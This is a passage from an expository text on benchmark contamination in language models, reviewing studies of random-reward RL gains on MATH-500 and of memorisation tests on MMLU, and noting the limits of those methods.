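The finding changed how researchers could interpret some surprising results from 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and is rewarded for each correct one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were wrong or random. This seemed to mean that almost any training signal could bring out a model's reasoning ability.

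Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by rewarding each answer with a probability of 50%, whether or not it was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved little or got worse. Formatting was part of the explanation. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 50.6% with questions in the standard chat format and 72.2% with questions in plain text, so much of the apparent gain only returned the model to a level it could already reach with plain text.

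Wu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to memory, and suggest a mechanism. The training method limits how far one update can move a word's probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections at the two limits roughly cancel out. A word with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. If random changes push its probability below 0.68, the method pushes it back up, but it can never reach the upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. On average, its probability therefore rises. Random rewards thus make words that were already very likely even more likely, and on MATH-500 these would include the words of memorised answers.

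To test this on problems that no model had seen, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions of 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded with the longer expressions, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

The experiment supports their explanation but does not isolate the effect of contamination. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers, because exactly correct ones were too rare. A model might also be very confident about a MATH-500 answer because the problem is easy for it. New competition problems of the same difficulty would have made a better control.

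Later results suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce such gains. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on their own unfiltered answers, without rewards. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose by 11.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, but no other model showed a clear overall gain. Qwen3-8B-Base gained only 0.9 points, although Wu and colleagues had found that it could complete 32% of MATH-500. Something else about the Qwen2.5 models, such as their sensitivity to format, probably contributes. Whatever the cause, a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated tests and more than one family of models.

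### Hidden options and missing words

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is correct, and ask it to supply the hidden one. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to work out, so a model that reproduces it may have seen the question. Reddy and Karmakar tested six models this way on 513 MMLU questions. Five of them reproduced the hidden option word for word 13% to 21% of the time. In a second test, the same five correctly filled in a word missing from the question 50% to 62% of the time.

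Reddy and Karmakar count a question as memorised if the model supplies the missing word or at least half of the words in the hidden option. By this standard, the models had memorised an average of 72.5% of the questions. That figure is almost certainly much too high, because a model can fill the gap in "Lima is the capital of ____" without having seen the question, and some hidden options are as predictable as those in the test by Xu and colleagues. The study has no unseen questions for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the correct completions were guesses. The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced a word or option exactly but often gave half of the option's words. It also got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, which suggests that the program misread its answers.

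### Why seen answers are harder to detect

If a model can complete a question from part of its text, that is evidence that it has seen the question, so completion tests can identify some seen questions. They cannot show that the rest are new, because a model may retain the answer without the wording, or may not continue the text. Comparing scores on old and fresh tests gives an estimate of how much exposure to the old test as a whole raised the score, but doesn't identify which questions the model has seen.

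None of these methods separates seen answers from novel ones. That distinction means little for school mathematics, where most answers are common numbers. To make it for factual questions, an outsider would need to know which names the training data contained and which facts about each one.

For questions about events after a model's training cutoff, researchers can roughly separate seen answers from novel ones. If a well-known politician wins an election after the cutoff, the question is new, but the model has almost certainly seen the politician's name. If the answer is a species that biologists named after the cutoff, it is probably novel. Researchers could give the model a news article about each event and compare its accuracy on the two kinds of question. This would test whether the model has more trouble with unfamiliar answers when the article contains the information it needs, but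 not how well it recalls facts from before the cutoff.
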